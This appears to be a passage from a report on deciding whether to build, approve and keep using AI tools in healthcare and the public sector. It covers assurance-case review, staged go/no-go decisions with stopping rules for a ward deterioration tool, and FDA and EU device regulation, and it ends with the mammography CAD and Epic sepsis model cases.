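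Independent challenge is meant to provide that check. According to *Assurance 2.0* (2020), however, outside reviewers usually get involved only occasionally, and mostly towards the end. Hawkins therefore wants the people writing the argument to stop after each layer and look for challenges to it before they write the next, with independent review as a later stage. QinetiQ's role also shows that a reviewer's independence is little use if the reviewer doesn't read the work.

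A reviewer can also look for counter-evidence and build the opposing case, which for the ward tool would mean arguing as strongly as possible that it harms patients. The reviewer could collect the records of patients who died with low scores, use the worst hospital's results instead of the average, and ask night nurses which alerts they ignore. If a serious effort produces only a weak case, that supports the tool better than another favourable test would.

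There is little evidence on how well these remedies work. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) cites several reports of engineers using defeaters on real systems, which shows that the method is practical but not that it prevents accidents. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) warns that the search for doubts can also suffer from confirmation bias if it isn't systematic. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard form for recording each doubt and demonstrates it in two case studies. Scoring the argument numerically is no substitute, since a NASA report found little evidence that any proposed method of calculating confidence would give trustworthy results.

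There is also little evidence that safety cases work. Habli and colleagues, who advocate them, concede that industries adopt them because they seem sensible, not because anyone has shown conclusively that they are effective. Leveson has argued that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have much higher accident rates. Peter Wilkinson calls this a "bold statement" in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. The comparison is hard to interpret because offshore drilling is dangerous and Britain introduced safety cases there in response to a disaster, so high accident rates may be the reason the industry has safety cases.

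The remedies would be fairly easy to test in a controlled experiment. Researchers could plant errors in a safety case, give it to two groups of reviewers, and ask only one group to search for defeaters. The hospital can do something similar on a small scale by putting a few deliberate errors into a draft, such as the wrong baseline or a test on the training data, and counting how many its reviewers find.

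## Who decides, and when projects are stopped

Once the hospital has a written justification for its ward tool, a person or body with the necessary authority must make a formal go/no-go decision, either letting the project continue or stopping it. A proposer, perhaps the medical director, makes the case for the tool. Reviewers, who should include a statistician and a nurse who works nights, check the case. Someone else then signs to accept the residual risk, and has to answer for that decision if patients come to harm.

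These roles should belong to different people. If the medical director both proposes the tool and accepts its risk, the person most enthusiastic about the project decides how much danger to patients is acceptable. Whoever accepts the risk also needs the power to reduce it by adding staff or switching the tool off.

The hospital repeats the decision at each stage, before it spends more money or exposes more patients. For the ward tool, the stages might look like this:

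| Stage | Evidence due | Result that should end the project |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Intended use, baseline, hazards and a rough estimate of benefit | A checklist or another night nurse would probably prevent as much harm for less money |
| Test on old records | Cases found and false alarms, for each group of patients | The tool finds no more cases than the present score for the same number of false alarms |
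| Shadow trial | True alerts that would have told staff something new | Fewer than 11 such alerts per 1,000 patients |
| Pilot on a few wards | How staff respond, compared with wards that don't have the tool | Staff overlook five or more patients per 1,000 whom they would otherwise have treated |
| Wider use | Serious harms, and performance on each ward | Performance falls below the earlier limits and the developer can't restore it |

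The two numerical limits come from the net-benefit formula, for a hospital that would act at a 5 per cent risk of deterioration. At that threshold, 200 false alarms cancel the benefit of about 10.5 newly found cases (200 × 0.05/0.95). The limit for the pilot is the number of overlooked patients that cancelled the tool's benefit in the earlier automation bias example.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers this decision in its AI Risk Management Framework. *Framing the Risk Management Framework* (Fergusson, 2023) describes the framework as voluntary and explains its four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Under "map", an organisation documents the system's potential benefits and its costs, including non-financial costs, and compares them with appropriate benchmarks (Mondaq, *Implementing the NIST Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*).

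Under "manage", the organisation determines whether the system achieves its purpose and "whether its development or deployment should proceed". NIST's guidance on this provision, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *MANAGE-1.1*, says that AI may not be the right solution and that formally weighing risks against benefits is standard practice. Related guidance in myctrl.tools' *MAP-1.3* says that a documented purpose makes go/no-go decisions clearer, and that an organisation can avoid a risk by not implementing the system.

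These provisions are sensible, but they don't specify how much benefit is enough. A hospital could follow them by recording some benefits and risks and concluding that the benefits outweigh the risks. It has to add its own limits, like those in the table, and name the person who will enforce them.

### When organisations stop

Most AI systems publicly known to have been abandoned had already been deployed. Chappidi and Singh searched the AIAAIC Repository, a public collection of AI incidents and controversies, which had 2,109 entries in October 2025. They found 143 entries in which the record of the organisation's response included words such as "suspension" and "scrapped". They excluded 52 of these, either because they did not involve an AI system or because nobody had really abandoned it. Of the remaining 91 systems, 77 (85 per cent) were abandoned after deployment, and about 5 per cent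 each at the proposal stage and during a pilot. Ethical concerns, such as discrimination or surveillance, contributed to 81 of the 91 decisions, and a shortage of resources contributed to only four.

A proposal that a committee turns down is unlikely to enter a repository of incidents, so it would be wrong to conclude that 85 per cent of abandoned AI projects fail after deployment. Outsiders also seldom see a project's budget, so the true number of cases involving a lack of resources is probably higher than four.

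To find less public cases, Chappidi and Singh surveyed people who work on AI systems. The 28 eligible respondents described 12 systems that their organisations had abandoned, and five that went ahead although the respondent thought they should have been stopped. Six of the 12 abandoned projects ended while the team was still defining the problem or collecting data, and only one ended at deployment. The reasons also differed from those in the more public cases. Across all 17 cases, respondents cited development problems, such as unsuitable data or poor performance, in 14, a shortage of resources in nine, and ethical concerns in three.

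Few respondents reported any formal process for deciding whether to build an AI system. The teams on two of the abandoned projects had trouble obtaining ground truth, the correct answers used to train and test a model, but still built a model before giving up. A go/no-go decision after data collection might have spared them that work.

The survey is small, and its respondents chose to answer open invitations on LinkedIn, Slack and mailing lists, so it can show that projects end for these reasons but not how often. Most of the systems were far from safety-critical, such as a tool that summarised notifications for software engineers. An exception was a system for detecting disease outbreaks, one of the five that continued against the respondent's judgment. The respondent attributed its weaknesses to development problems and a shortage of resources.

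*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) examines how organisations come to abandon systems under outside pressure. It covers 40 algorithms that critics wanted to end, 24 of which had ended in at least one place. The campaigns tended to go through six phases, though not always in order. People discovered the system or its harms, gathered evidence, publicised it and argued with the owner. The owner or an authority then decided whether to repair or abandon the system. The last phase, which the paper calls "death", includes whatever happens to the people the system has already harmed. In most cases the owners did not revisit past decisions.

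Most of the abandoned systems ended because an organisation that built or used them chose to stop. When courts or regulators ended a system, it took much longer, often several years. In Idaho, an algorithm cut people's home-care benefits, and their lawyers spent 2,000 hours on the case and more than $40,000 on experts. In Oregon, officials stopped a pilot of a child-welfare tool two weeks after a critical Associated Press story. The pilot had been running for four years, which suggests that it had no effective stopping rule of its own.

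Johnson and colleagues relied on public documents and chose cases with plenty of them, so they probably overstate the importance of publicity. They also acknowledge that owners may have had private reasons for stopping, such as pressure from shareholders. Outside criticism is a poor substitute for a go/no-go decision, because critics usually learn about a system only once it is in use. Pittsburgh had experimented with predictive policing for more than a year before the public knew.

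### How public agencies decide whether to build

In *Studying Up Public Sector AI* (2024), Kawakami, Coston and colleagues interviewed 16 people at three US agencies about how they choose AI tools for social services. At one agency, a team had built a tool to score reports of possible child maltreatment, but a director blocked it. The director, who belonged to a minority, had been a teenage parent and had once been called into child services, doubted that the score would have helped in that situation. The development team's manager thought the tool would have rated the director's family as very low risk. The agency could have investigated the disagreement by running old cases of young parents through the tool. But several participants said such decisions depended on who was in charge, and different leaders had held opposite views of AI.

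Leaders and developers often attributed frontline workers' objections to ignorance of the technology or fear for their jobs, and tried to "convince" them. Workers who had piloted the tools had more specific worries. One expected the extra data entry to add to an already heavy workload. Another feared that a lawyer would use a low score in court to argue for returning children to a violent home. An agency could address both problems if it heard about them during design.

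One leader avoided lawyers because "they only consider the risks and not the benefits". Inviting somebody who can explain the benefits would be a better response than leaving the lawyers out, even if the complaint may be true of some lawyers. Kawakami and colleagues contacted 19 agencies to recruit these three, which they believe were more advanced than most in their thinking about AI. Other agencies may therefore decide with even less discussion.

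The same researchers developed *The Situate AI Guidebook* (Kawakami, Coston and colleagues, 2024) for these early discussions. Between November 2022 and June 2023, they worked with 32 people from four agencies and three community groups, including agency leaders, developers, frontline workers and community advocates. Participants suggested questions that an agency should discuss before building a tool and commented on those from earlier participants.

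The result has 132 questions: 52 about goals and intended use, 38 about society and the law, 18 about data and modelling, and 24 about how the organisation would govern the tool. One question is what problems the tool would create elsewhere if it did its job perfectly. That question could have helped a developer in the study whose leaders had asked for a model to find fraud where nobody suspected any. The developer realised that the model would produce more referrals than staff could investigate. On the ward, a perfectly accurate tool could still raise more alerts than the response team could answer.

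An agency using the guidebook appoints a facilitator, who chooses the topics and invites the relevant people. They discuss a selection of questions, and the facilitator writes a report with a recommendation, the reasons for it, any further work needed and the main counter-arguments. The agency then publishes the report and invites comments, but somebody still has to make the decision. The first design required everyone to agree on the recommendation, but participants thought this was impractical.

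The agencies planned to pilot the guidebook, but nobody appears to have published a test of whether it leads to better decisions. Its website, *Situate AI Guidebook*, labels version 1 a work in progress. The participants' support is evidence that the questions are relevant to their work, but much weaker evidence that the answers would lead an agency to drop a project its director wanted.

### Why weak projects survive

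The sunk-cost fallacy is the mistake of continuing with something because of what one has already spent on it. Suppose the hospital has spent £400,000 on its tool, needs another £200,000 to finish it, and expects the finished tool to be worth £150,000 after allowing for its harms. The hospital should stop, because finishing the tool would cost more than it is expected to be worth, and the £400,000 is gone either way. Kawakami and colleagues observe that teams become more reluctant to explore alternatives once they have invested in an idea.

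Late in a weak project, though, finishing can be the right choice because little of the cost remains. If finishing the tool would cost only £100,000, the hospital would gain £50,000 by doing so, even though it should have refused the whole £500,000 project at the start. This is another reason to take the first go/no-go decision seriously, although that decision is also the one most exposed to optimism bias. At later decisions, the hospital has to include the cost of running and monitoring the tool in what it still has to spend, or almost any nearly finished project will look worthwhile.

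Sponsors can also keep a weak project going. Chappidi and Singh list insufficient support from leaders as one reason organisations abandon AI systems, and cite an argument that success requires both an internal champion and an executive sponsor. A good tool needs somebody to find money and staff for it, but a sponsor's support is poor evidence that the tool works.

Vendors may withhold the evidence a reviewer needs. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Kawakami et al., 2024), which draws on interviews with 19 employees in seven cities, describes a city where a council member noticed that a tool for assessing road conditions was directing investment to some of the wealthiest neighbourhoods. The vendor refused to explain the scores because they were proprietary. Officials thought a stricter contract might have helped, but feared that vendors would sell to less demanding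 customers instead. The paper concludes that long-established purchasing rules determine which AI a city buys and who has power over it.

Some AI never gets a go/no-go decision because vendors add it to existing software in an update without telling the customer. Before signing a contract, a hospital or city should therefore negotiate access to test results, notice of new AI features and the right to cancel, because it will have much less bargaining power afterwards.

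There is less evidence about reviewers who depend on the project they review. The closest evidence is from Kawakami and colleagues' interviews, in which a frontline worker said that colleagues had piloted a tool without really evaluating it. The worker suggested that they might have feared insulting the developers, lacked time or not understood what feedback the developers wanted. Another interviewee, a researcher who kept asking whom the agency's tools were meant to benefit, said that people were tired of the question. These are individual accounts, but it is reasonable to expect reviewers to speak up less when their manager runs the project. The ward tool's reviewers should report to whoever accepts the risk, and the hospital should give them paid time for the work.

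### Approval in stages

Staged approval limits what an organisation can lose before it has good evidence. California's Office of Data and Innovation (ODI, 2025) recommends an early check of whether a department has the data it needs, followed by a proof of concept that uses only public data. A department contracts for a working tool only if the proof of concept succeeds. The National Academies' *Improving How State and Local Governments Use AI* (2025) includes similar advice to pilot a tool in one part of an organisation and develop criteria for judging whether it helps.

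The weakness of this approach is that a committee that has approved three small steps may treat the fourth as a formality. Stopping rules written in advance make this harder, because the proposer has already agreed to the limit. Projects can be stopped after a pilot, as Amsterdam did when it cancelled a model for screening welfare applications.

A stopping rule can lead to the wrong decision if the evidence is weak. Suppose the shadow trial covers 1,000 patients and the hospital stops the project if there are fewer than 11 new true alerts. A tool that averages 20 per 1,000, as in the earlier example, has only about a 1 per cent chance of being stopped. A tool that averages five has about a 1 per cent chance of passing. But a tool that averages 10, just below the break-even point, would pass about 42 per cent of the time. A trial of this size can therefore tell a good tool from a bad one,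 but it can't settle a close case.

Repeated attempts make the problem worse. If the hospital let the developer of that last tool run three separate trials and accepted any pass, the chance of approval would rise to 1 − 0.58³, or about 80 per cent. The rule therefore has to specify how many patients each trial includes and how many attempts the developer gets. If the developer changes the model and wants another trial, the reviewers should see the failed results as well as the new ones.

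The hospital may have a good reason to override its own rule, for example if a computer failure stopped half the alerts during the trial. The person who accepts the risk should make that decision in writing, and the proposer should not be able to make it alone. Stopping the tool needs to be quicker, so if a patient in the pilot is seriously harmed and the tool may have caused it, any senior nurse should be able to switch it off while the hospital investigates.

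Abandoned projects can also come back. Malta stopped a video-surveillance programme called "Safe City" and years later appointed a new board to oversee it. Several of Chappidi and Singh's respondents expected their organisations to return to systems they had dropped. Chappidi and Singh recommend that organisations write down the conditions for reopening a project. For the ward tool, a good result from a new version in another hospital's shadow trial might be enough to reopen the project, but a new medical director's support would not.

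## Medicine: what regulators require and what evidence they receive

If the hospital buys its ward tool instead of building it, the manufacturer has to manage the tool's risks before selling it, and a regulator or an approved inspection body usually has to agree to the sale. But for most AI devices in the United States, nobody has had to show that the device helps patients, although a hospital might reasonably assume that somebody has.

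### When the manufacturer weighs benefit against risk

ISO 14971 is the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. Van Vroonhoven, who led the working group behind the 2019 edition, explains its procedure in *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971*. A company's top management first sets a policy for deciding which risks are acceptable. The development team then turns the policy into criteria and writes them into a plan before anyone evaluates the finished device.

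The team then estimates each risk. It can split the probability of harm, P, into two parts:

P = P1 × P2

P1 is the probability that a hazardous situation arises, and P2 is the probability that the situation leads to harm. In the earlier example of automation bias, P1 is 0.005, because five in every 1,000 patients are overlooked, and P2 is 0.1, because one in ten of those is seriously harmed. Multiplying them gives P, which is 0.0005, or one serious harm per 2,000 patients.

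If a risk fails the criteria, the team has to reduce it, preferably by making the design safer. The second choice is a protective measure such as an alarm, and the last is a warning or instructions for users. Suppose the ward tool misses some patients' decline because heart drugs affect their pulse. The developer could train a model that doesn't rely on the pulse, make the software withhold a score for these patients, or put a warning in the manual. The warning is the cheapest option, but a tired nurse is most likely to miss it.

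The manufacturer weighs benefits against risk at two points in the procedure. The first is when a single risk still fails the criteria and reducing it further isn't practicable. The manufacturer may then gather data and literature to determine whether the device's benefits outweigh that risk. If they don't, the manufacturer has to change the device or narrow its intended use, for example by excluding patients on those drugs. If neither is enough, it must stop developing the device.

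The second point applies to every device. Once each individual risk is acceptable, the manufacturer has to weigh all the residual risks together against the benefits of the intended use, because several small risks can add up to a large one. Under the previous edition, manufacturers could first judge the overall risk against their criteria and consider the benefits only if the risk did not meet them.

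The manufacturer makes both judgements using criteria it has set itself. The standard also defines benefit broadly enough to include a "positive impact on patient management", which need not improve anyone's health. After the device goes on sale, the manufacturer has to keep checking whether the benefits outweigh the risks. They may not if the device helps less than expected or a safer alternative has appeared.

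To be sold in the European Union, a medical device must have risks that are acceptable "when weighed against the benefits to the patient", under Annex I of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), known as the Medical Device Regulation. Manufacturers must also reduce risks as far as they can without worsening the ratio of benefit to risk. The British standards body BSI advises them in *ISO 14971:2019 Risk Management for Medical Devices* to keep adding controls until another one would achieve nothing or would worsen that ratio.

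The EU rule is stricter than ALARP, which also takes cost into account, but it still needs a stopping point. The ward tool's developer, for example, should lower the alert threshold only until the extra false alarms would do more harm than the extra detections prevent.

For all but the lowest-risk devices, a notified body (an organisation that an EU country has designated to assess products) must verify that the manufacturer's clinical evidence and benefit-risk determination are adequate. It must also check how far the data support any claims about innovative features.

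### The factors the FDA considers

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes its own benefit-risk determination for two groups of devices. High-risk devices, such as many implants, need premarket approval. New types of device with low or moderate risk can use a route called De Novo. FDA's *Factors to Consider When Making Benefit-Risk Determinations in Medical Device Premarket Approval* (2019) covers both routes.

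Reviewers consider what kind of benefit a device brings, how large it is, how likely a patient is to get it and how long it lasts. A large benefit may justify a risk even if few patients get it, while a small benefit may have to reach many patients to do so. Reviewers weigh these benefits against the severity, number, likelihood and duration of harms. For a diagnostic device, these include harms from wrong results. A false positive can lead to needless treatment, and a false negative can keep a patient from getting effective treatment.

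One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is an implant for people with a severe chronic condition who have tried everything else. It has a 75 per cent chance of bringing substantial relief, but the surgery has a 1 per cent chance of killing the patient, and nobody knows whether the relief lasts beyond a year. The FDA would probably approve it, because most patients would accept the risk and have few alternatives, and specially trained surgeons could reduce the danger.

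Alternatives can also count against a device. The FDA refused to approve an implanted heart-failure monitor that saved patients about three days in hospital, because implanting it took two days and similar devices that didn't require surgery offered about the same benefit. But it approved a device for treating a rare terminal cancer, even though the device seemed to work only about as well as the standard treatment, because its side effects were less severe.

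The FDA also considers studies of patients' preferences. It calls a risk unreasonable if no set of reasonable patients would accept it in return for the probable benefit. This test suits implants, which patients can refuse, better than tools used on a ward, because few patients know which score their nurses are using.

No formula combines these factors. On a worksheet, reviewers rate the uncertainty about benefits and about risks as low, medium or high, and then explain their conclusion. Good sensitivity can count as evidence of clinical benefit for a diagnostic device, so even this review doesn't always involve patient outcomes. However, an unproven link between a surrogate measure and an outcome counts as a source of uncertainty on the worksheet.

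FDA reviewers may accept a smaller benefit from a De Novo device because its risks are lower. They may also accept more uncertainty about a new technology that meets an unmet medical need. The agency can sometimes approve a device on condition that the manufacturer collects more data after sale.

### The route most devices take

Most AI devices never go through this review. They get a 510(k) clearance, named after a section of US device law. The manufacturer must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, an earlier device legally on the market.

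FDA's *Benefit-Risk Factors to Consider When Determining Substantial Equivalence in Premarket Notifications* (2018) sets out the test for substantial equivalence. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. If it also has the same technological characteristics, the two are equivalent. If the technology differs, the difference must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the manufacturer must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

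Manufacturers don't typically include clinical data in these applications, and the FDA does not recommend a benefit-risk assessment for most of them. Whether it recommends one depends on how the new device compares with the predicate:

| | Higher risk than the predicate | Same or lower risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Same or greater benefit** | Benefit-risk assessment recommended | Generally equivalent, with no assessment |
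| **Smaller benefit** | Generally not equivalent, with no assessment | Benefit-risk assessment recommended |

The 510(k) test resembles the French GAMAB rule for transport, except that a French reference system needs a good safety record, while a predicate needs only the right legal status. The predicate's manufacturer may have obtained that status by comparing the device with an older one, and the chain of comparisons can go back to products on sale before 28 May 1976. About a third of the AI devices cleared by this route descend from devices without AI.

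Small losses can accumulate along such a chain. Suppose a device detects 90 per cent of cases of a disease and its successor detects 88 per cent. A test on 300 people with the disease has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so it could easily miss the difference. If each new device lost another two points, the fifth successor would detect only 80 per cent of cases, even if each had looked equivalent to the one before it.

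The chain may also start with a device whose benefit nobody established. If the first warning score detected deterioration without saving anyone, later scores could match it perfectly and still save no one. The 510(k) route compares a new product with an older one, but to justify using it, a hospital needs to compare it with the care patients would otherwise get.

### Changes to the rules

AI also changes more often than most devices. Manufacturers can agree with the FDA in advance on a plan for specified changes, such as retraining a model, so that they don't need a new clearance each time. In January 2025 the FDA also issued draft guidance on managing AI-enabled devices throughout their life, from training data to monitoring after sale. The draft covers what manufacturers should submit and does not replace the substantial equivalence test.

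Some decision-support software needs no FDA clearance. US law excludes it from the definition of a medical device if, among other conditions, a health professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on this exclusion and relaxed its approach to some programs that give a single recommendation instead of several options. When a program is excluded, the hospital may be the first organisation other than the vendor to ask whether it helps patients.

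In Europe, the AI Act will add requirements for high-risk systems, but later than planned. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that an amending regulation postponed them to December 2027 for standalone systems in eight listed fields, and to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the Act is expected to take full effect.

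*IA : que prévoit l'accord sur la simplification du règlement sur l'intelligence artificielle ?* (Wery, 2026) reports that the political agreement behind the delay also aimed to remove double regulation. The AI Act may therefore add less to the device rules than its original version would have. Until the new duties apply, the Medical Device Regulation remains the main European check on whether a medical AI system's benefits outweigh its risks.

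### What the published evidence contains

The FDA publishes summaries of the evidence behind its decisions. It authorised 691 AI devices between September 1995 and July 2023, 668 (96.7 per cent) of them through the 510(k) route, 20 through De Novo and three through premarket approval. The summaries for 323 of these devices do not report a study design. Of the 368 that do, six (1.6 per cent) cite a randomised trial. Only three of the 691 summaries report patient outcomes, even when vital signs are counted as an outcome alongside survival.

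Basic information about accuracy was often missing too. Only 166 summaries included the device's sensitivity, and only 31 described the demographics of the people in the study. A hospital usually could not tell from the summary whether the manufacturer had tested the device on patients like its own. Manufacturers may have given the FDA evidence that the summaries omit, so these figures measure only what the public can check.

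By November 2024 the FDA's database of adverse events contained 489 reports about 36 of these devices, including 30 injuries and one death. These counts may understate the harm, because the database depends heavily on people recognising and reporting problems, and people can easily overlook a device's failure to give a warning.

In a more recent survey, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked beyond the summaries for trials of every AI device that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They searched a database of medical papers for outcome studies, collected trial registration numbers from the FDA's summary pages, and looked for those trials' results.

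Of the 1,357 devices, 34 (2.5 per cent) were linked to registered trials. The main outcome was one that matters directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or quality of life, in three trials, accuracy or another surrogate in 28, and an effect on the process of care in the remaining three. Radiology accounted for 1,059 of the devices but only three of the trials. Companies sponsored 32 of the 34 trials.

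The paper's method does not fully support its title. Both searches could have missed a trial that academics ran after clearance if nobody had linked it to the FDA's page, and some of those pages were not fully readable. Abulibdeh and colleagues call the trials prospective but classify four of them as retrospective. It is safer to treat the count of three as a minimum. Even if the true number were ten times as high, about 98 per cent of the devices would have no trial of patient outcomes.

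Recalls are another source of evidence, although a recall can mean a software correction as well as a product's removal. Lee, Kramer and colleagues, in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall records. They found 182 recall events affecting 60 devices, counting each pairing of a device with a recall number as one event. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of the events.

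About 43 per cent of the recall events happened within a year of clearance, roughly double the figure for all 510(k) devices, but only about 3.4 per cent of the devices had a recall in their first year. Many of the devices were too new to have had a late recall, which raises the share of early ones.

Lee and colleagues found that devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. This is some evidence for more testing, although the type of product may explain part of the difference. The analysis adjusted for the type of manufacturer, year of clearance and medical specialty, but not for whether the device included hardware, which can have its own faults.

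*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 903 devices and 43 recalls. Manufacturers recalled 12.1 per cent of devices that combined software with hardware, compared with 2.1 per cent of software-only devices.

After adjusting for this and other features, Ren and colleagues estimated that devices with missing information about clinical studies had a recall rate 1.39 times that of devices with such studies. The 95 per cent credible interval, the range that probably contains the true ratio, was 0.84 to 3.52, so there may be no difference. They still reported an association because they required only an 80 per cent probability that the risk was higher.

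More testing before sale would plausibly prevent recalls, but these studies don't establish that. Recalls also don't measure benefit, because a device that works exactly as described but helps nobody may never be recalled.

### How much evidence would be proportionate

Many of these devices are modest aids, and an outcome trial for every one would be disproportionate. If a program measures the volume of a heart chamber and doctors already know how to use that measurement, the manufacturer mainly has to show that the measurements are correct. A trial large enough to detect an effect on deaths could cost more than the product will earn. The company might also replace the tested version before the trial finished, as Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge.

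US law also contains "least burdensome" provisions, meant to keep the FDA from demanding more evidence than a decision needs. Thin evidence is not unique to AI. Abulibdeh and colleagues did not compare the 1,357 devices with other devices or sort them by risk, so their count does not show how many should have had an outcome trial.

This defence works for the heart-measurement program but not for a tool that changes which patients get treatment. Calling a tool a "low-risk aid" can also mislead, because the label leaves out automation bias. All 691 devices in the earlier survey were in class II, the middle of the FDA's three risk classes. That class is too broad to separate a measuring aid from a tool that sets the order in which a doctor reads patients' scans.

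A trial should measure outcomes that match the benefit claimed. A study of reporting times and errors may be enough if a vendor promises faster reports, but a promise of fewer deaths has to be tested by counting deaths.

Abulibdeh and colleagues propose collecting evidence in three stages. Before clearance, the manufacturer would test the device on old records from a varied group of patients and report their demographics. Around the time of clearance, it would run a study of at least 500 people in ordinary clinical work to assess safety and usability. After clearance, a trial of at least 2,000 people at several centres would measure patient outcomes and compare results between groups.

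The stages are sensible, but 2,000 people is often too few. With 1,000 in each half of the trial, researchers would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in serious harm from 10 per cent of patients to about 6.5 per cent. If only 1 per cent would suffer the harm without the tool, the tool would have to prevent almost all of that harm for researchers to have the same chance of detecting the effect. Comparisons between subgroups of patients would be weaker still. The DeepCARS trial, with 72,700 planned patients, is closer to the size needed to test a ward tool. The required size should therefore depend on how common the outcome is and how large an effect the manufacturer claims.

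Leaving the outcome trial until after clearance also gives the company less reason to find out that its device doesn't work, because it can already sell it. Lee and colleagues suggest clearances that expire unless the manufacturer supplies confirmatory data. The FDA would then no longer have to prove that a device was useless before removing it. But hospitals that had reorganised their wards around a tool would press for an extension, so the FDA would need to set the deadline and the required result in advance and be willing to enforce them.

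Some of this is possible under existing law, since the FDA can already order manufacturers to monitor certain class II devices after sale. Insurers could also act without a new approval system. Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that insurers now cover cleared devices whether or not anyone has shown a benefit, and should instead pay according to demonstrated benefit. A manufacturer that claims its tool saves lives would then have a financial reason to run an outcome trial even if the FDA never required one.

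## Medical AI after approval: promised and measured benefits

For years, American insurers paid extra for software that helps radiologists read mammograms, although studies of ordinary practice found no benefit to women. Many hospitals also adopted Epic's sepsis model before outsiders had tested it. The evidence on AI-supported breast screening is much better, because researchers in Sweden tested it in a large randomised trial.

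### Computer-aided detection in mammography

Computer-aided detection (CAD), an earlier generation of image analysis than today's AI systems, marks suspicious areas on a mammogram for the radiologist to check again. In June 1998 the FDA approved the first such device, R2 Technology's ImageChecker. The FDA (1998) said that it could reduce the number of women diagnosed late because a radiologist had missed something.

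Studies found that ImageChecker raised radiologists' detection rate from about 80 cancers in 100 to almost 88, according to Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Approves ImageChecker Computer System*. The device went through premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding route. But *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) points out that the early studies took place in laboratories and used selected mammograms.

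*Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* reports a test in which nineteen radiologists read 120 cases, 31 of them from women whose cancer had appeared after an apparently normal mammogram. With CAD, they identified the cancer in 42 per cent of readings where one was present, up from 32 per cent without it. They also wanted to call back 24 per cent of the women without cancer, up from 17 per cent.

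About a quarter of the women in that test had cancer, compared with roughly five in 1,000 at an ordinary screening. If the same changes occurred there, CAD would find one extra cancer for every 2,000 women screened and call back about 140 more healthy women. The test cases were unusually hard, so this is not a forecast. But it shows that the same percentages mean many more false alarms for each extra cancer found when the disease is rare. Anyone could have done this calculation before paying for the software.

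In 2001, radiologists used CAD for less than 5 per cent of US screening mammograms. Congress then required Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, to cover it, and Medicare increased its payment in 2002. By 2008, radiologists were using CAD for 74 per cent of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

Seven of 43 mammography facilities in three states adopted computer-aided detection (CAD) between 1998 and 2002. Their radiologists found 4.15 cancers per 1,000 mammograms before adoption and 4.20 after it, almost no change. Biopsies rose by a fifth, from 14.7 to 17.6 per 1,000. Specificity, the share of women without cancer who get the all-clear, fell from 90.2 to 87.2 per cent. One estimate from these records is that CAD led to 157 extra call-backs and 15 extra biopsies for each additional cancer found.

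Sensitivity rose from 80.4 to 84.0 per cent, but only 156 of the mammograms read with CAD came from women with cancer, so the rise could easily be due to chance. The share of cancers that were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts, also rose, from 28 to 37 per cent. Some of these growths would never become dangerous, so finding more of them is a less certain benefit than finding more invasive cancers.

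Lehman and colleagues addressed two objections that supporters of CAD could still raise, that radiologists needed time to learn the system and that the earlier images were on film. They compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with CAD and 129,807 read without it, from 2003 to 2009. Sensitivity was 85.3 per cent with CAD and 87.3 per cent without, specificity was almost identical, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD made no difference.

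CAD may have caused some radiologists to miss cancers. Among the 107 who worked both with and without it, sensitivity was 83.3 per cent with CAD and 89.6 per cent without. Automation bias could explain this, since an earlier experiment found that radiologists were less likely to report a visible growth if the software did not mark it. Lehman and colleagues urge caution because the result comes from a subgroup, and they could not rule out that radiologists used CAD more often for difficult cases.

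The laboratory gain might disappear in a clinic because the radiologist would have to dismiss all the false marks and still act on the one that showed an additional cancer. Even on the most optimistic view, CAD would find one more cancer per 1,000 women and put 2,000 to 4,000 false marks on their images.

The justification failed on its benefit claim, which relied on a surrogate measured under artificial conditions. The decision to pay for CAD was also at fault, because it came before there was good evidence from ordinary practice. By 2015, CAD cost more than $400 million a year in the United States. The Hospitalist's *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD* reported on a commentary by Joshua Fenton, a physician at the University of California, Davis.

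Medicare could have obtained better evidence by paying for CAD only at clinics that took part in a trial comparing one radiologist using CAD with one working without it, the choice that American clinics mostly faced. A large European trial randomised women, but it compared one radiologist using CAD with two working without it. A reliable study of CAD's effect on sensitivity would have needed about 750,000 mammograms, half of them read with CAD, which is only about nine days of American screening at the rate that Lehman and colleagues report.

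### The Epic sepsis model

Each hour of delay in treating sepsis is associated with a 4 per cent increase in mortality, according to research cited in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. A sepsis alarm is therefore expected to save lives by helping staff recognise the condition earlier and give antibiotics sooner.

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, say that hospitals commonly introduce such tools without testing them on their own patients. Hospitals that skipped this testing had to rely on the developer's results, which were better than those from independent tests of Epic's model.

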